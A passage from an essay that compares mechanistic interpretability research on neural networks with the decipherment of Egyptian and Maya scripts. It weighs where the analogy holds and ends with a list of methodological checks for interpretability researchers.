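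The evidence is also limited because Zhang and McCoy chose the roles, and did so for sequences of fixed length and sentences with a fixed pattern. Real text has no such pattern, and nobody can tell in advance which roles a network would use for it, or whether it would use roles at all. Their account includes the linear representation hypothesis, since it still adds vectors, but it covers the structure of a text as well as its contents.

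### How far the comparison with decipherment holds

These studies compare interpretability with other sciences, but none tests a comparison with decipherment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside a model, likens interpretability to the study of the human mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think researchers should approach networks as naturalists approach a complex system. The history of the two scripts can suggest where interpretability researchers might be mistaken, but it cannot show how a network works.

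The closest parallel with decipherment is partial success. Researchers can work out the character count for themselves, just as the dates were the part of a Maya inscription that Förstemann could check by arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that their geometric method is straightforward for known quantities but difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale. Researchers therefore learn little from success with counts about how a network represents a concept such as irony.

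Researchers also have too much freedom in choosing labels, as the random networks showed, though far less than Kircher had in his readings. The labels are in human words, and a network may use distinctions that no human words express. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the contrary assumption, that people can understand the algorithms successful networks learn, the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that this kind of research can succeed only if the principle is true, which is a reason to hope that it is but not evidence for it.

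In other ways, interpretability researchers are far better off than any decipherer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these researchers know every parameter and connection of the network, can repeat an experiment exactly, and can alter any activation precisely. They can also generate as much text as they need and record how the network processes it. Thompson could only argue about why a scribe drew a jade symbol, because he had no way to replace the symbol with another and watch how a Maya reader responded.

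These advantages should make a mistaken theory short-lived, because interpretability researchers don't face the shortage of evidence that protected the old theories. They also seem more willing than Thompson was to test their own favored ideas. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, for example, co-wrote the study in which Kantamneni and colleagues examined a sparse autoencoder he had helped design. However, most of this work is on small or older models, and results may differ in the largest ones.

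The biggest difference from decipherment is that a network may not have a script at all. Scribes wrote for other people, so they had to share conventions, and there was a right answer to what the lion in "Ptolemy" stood for. Activations only have to be usable by later layers of the same network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, discuss two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, that use different internal mechanisms to complete sentences like the one about Juana. Their measure of whether two models work the same way averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

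A neural network may not have a single correct description. Williams and colleagues question the ambition of "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase they quote from Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a joint list by researchers from many institutions. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the true one. This is a fair point about levels of detail, but two descriptions that make opposite predictions about the same intervention cannot both be right.

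If the present framework is mistaken, the mistake is more likely to resemble Champollion's in 1822 than Kircher's. Champollion had the right values for many signs but the wrong idea of the system they belonged to. Interventions leave little doubt that networks use information carried by directions in activation space. The evidence is weaker that a list of directions, each with one label, describes how a network represents things. Representations that lie on curves and representations of roles both suggest that such a list leaves out much of the structure.

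### Checks that the decipherments suggest

Researchers already use some of these, though not routinely.

- Try the method on something meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend that anyone who scores labels for a trained network should report the score for a random one beside it.
- Settle the rules before looking at the results. Champollion's 200 letters and Knorozov's early unstable vowels both made it too easy to find a word that fitted. A researcher who tries ever more flexible alignment maps until one works has the same problem.
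- Use each value somewhere new. A label based on news articles should predict what happens when somebody strengthens that direction in a conversation or a computer program. The filler-role account should predict many more combinations that nobody used to fit it.
- Don't judge the system by its easiest part. Greek names misled Young about hieroglyphs, and dates misled Thompson about Maya glyphs. Numbers and single words may be equally unrepresentative of what a network encodes, so researchers should also pick directions at random and report how many they cannot explain.
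- Keep a test with a known answer. The Canopus Decree did this for Egyptian. Sun and Toneva built networks by hand to follow six known procedures for checking a list of numbers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Their measure separated the sorters from the counters without any description of the procedures.
- Examine what is left over. Mayanists long neglected the glyphs between the dates. The ordinary sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested left about 15 percent of the variation unexplained, and curves or roles could be part of it.
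- Work out what a rival theory predicts, as Proskouriakoff did when she asked which dates an astronomical record would contain. For a list of concepts and the filler-role account, the test is a familiar word in a role where the researcher has never seen it.
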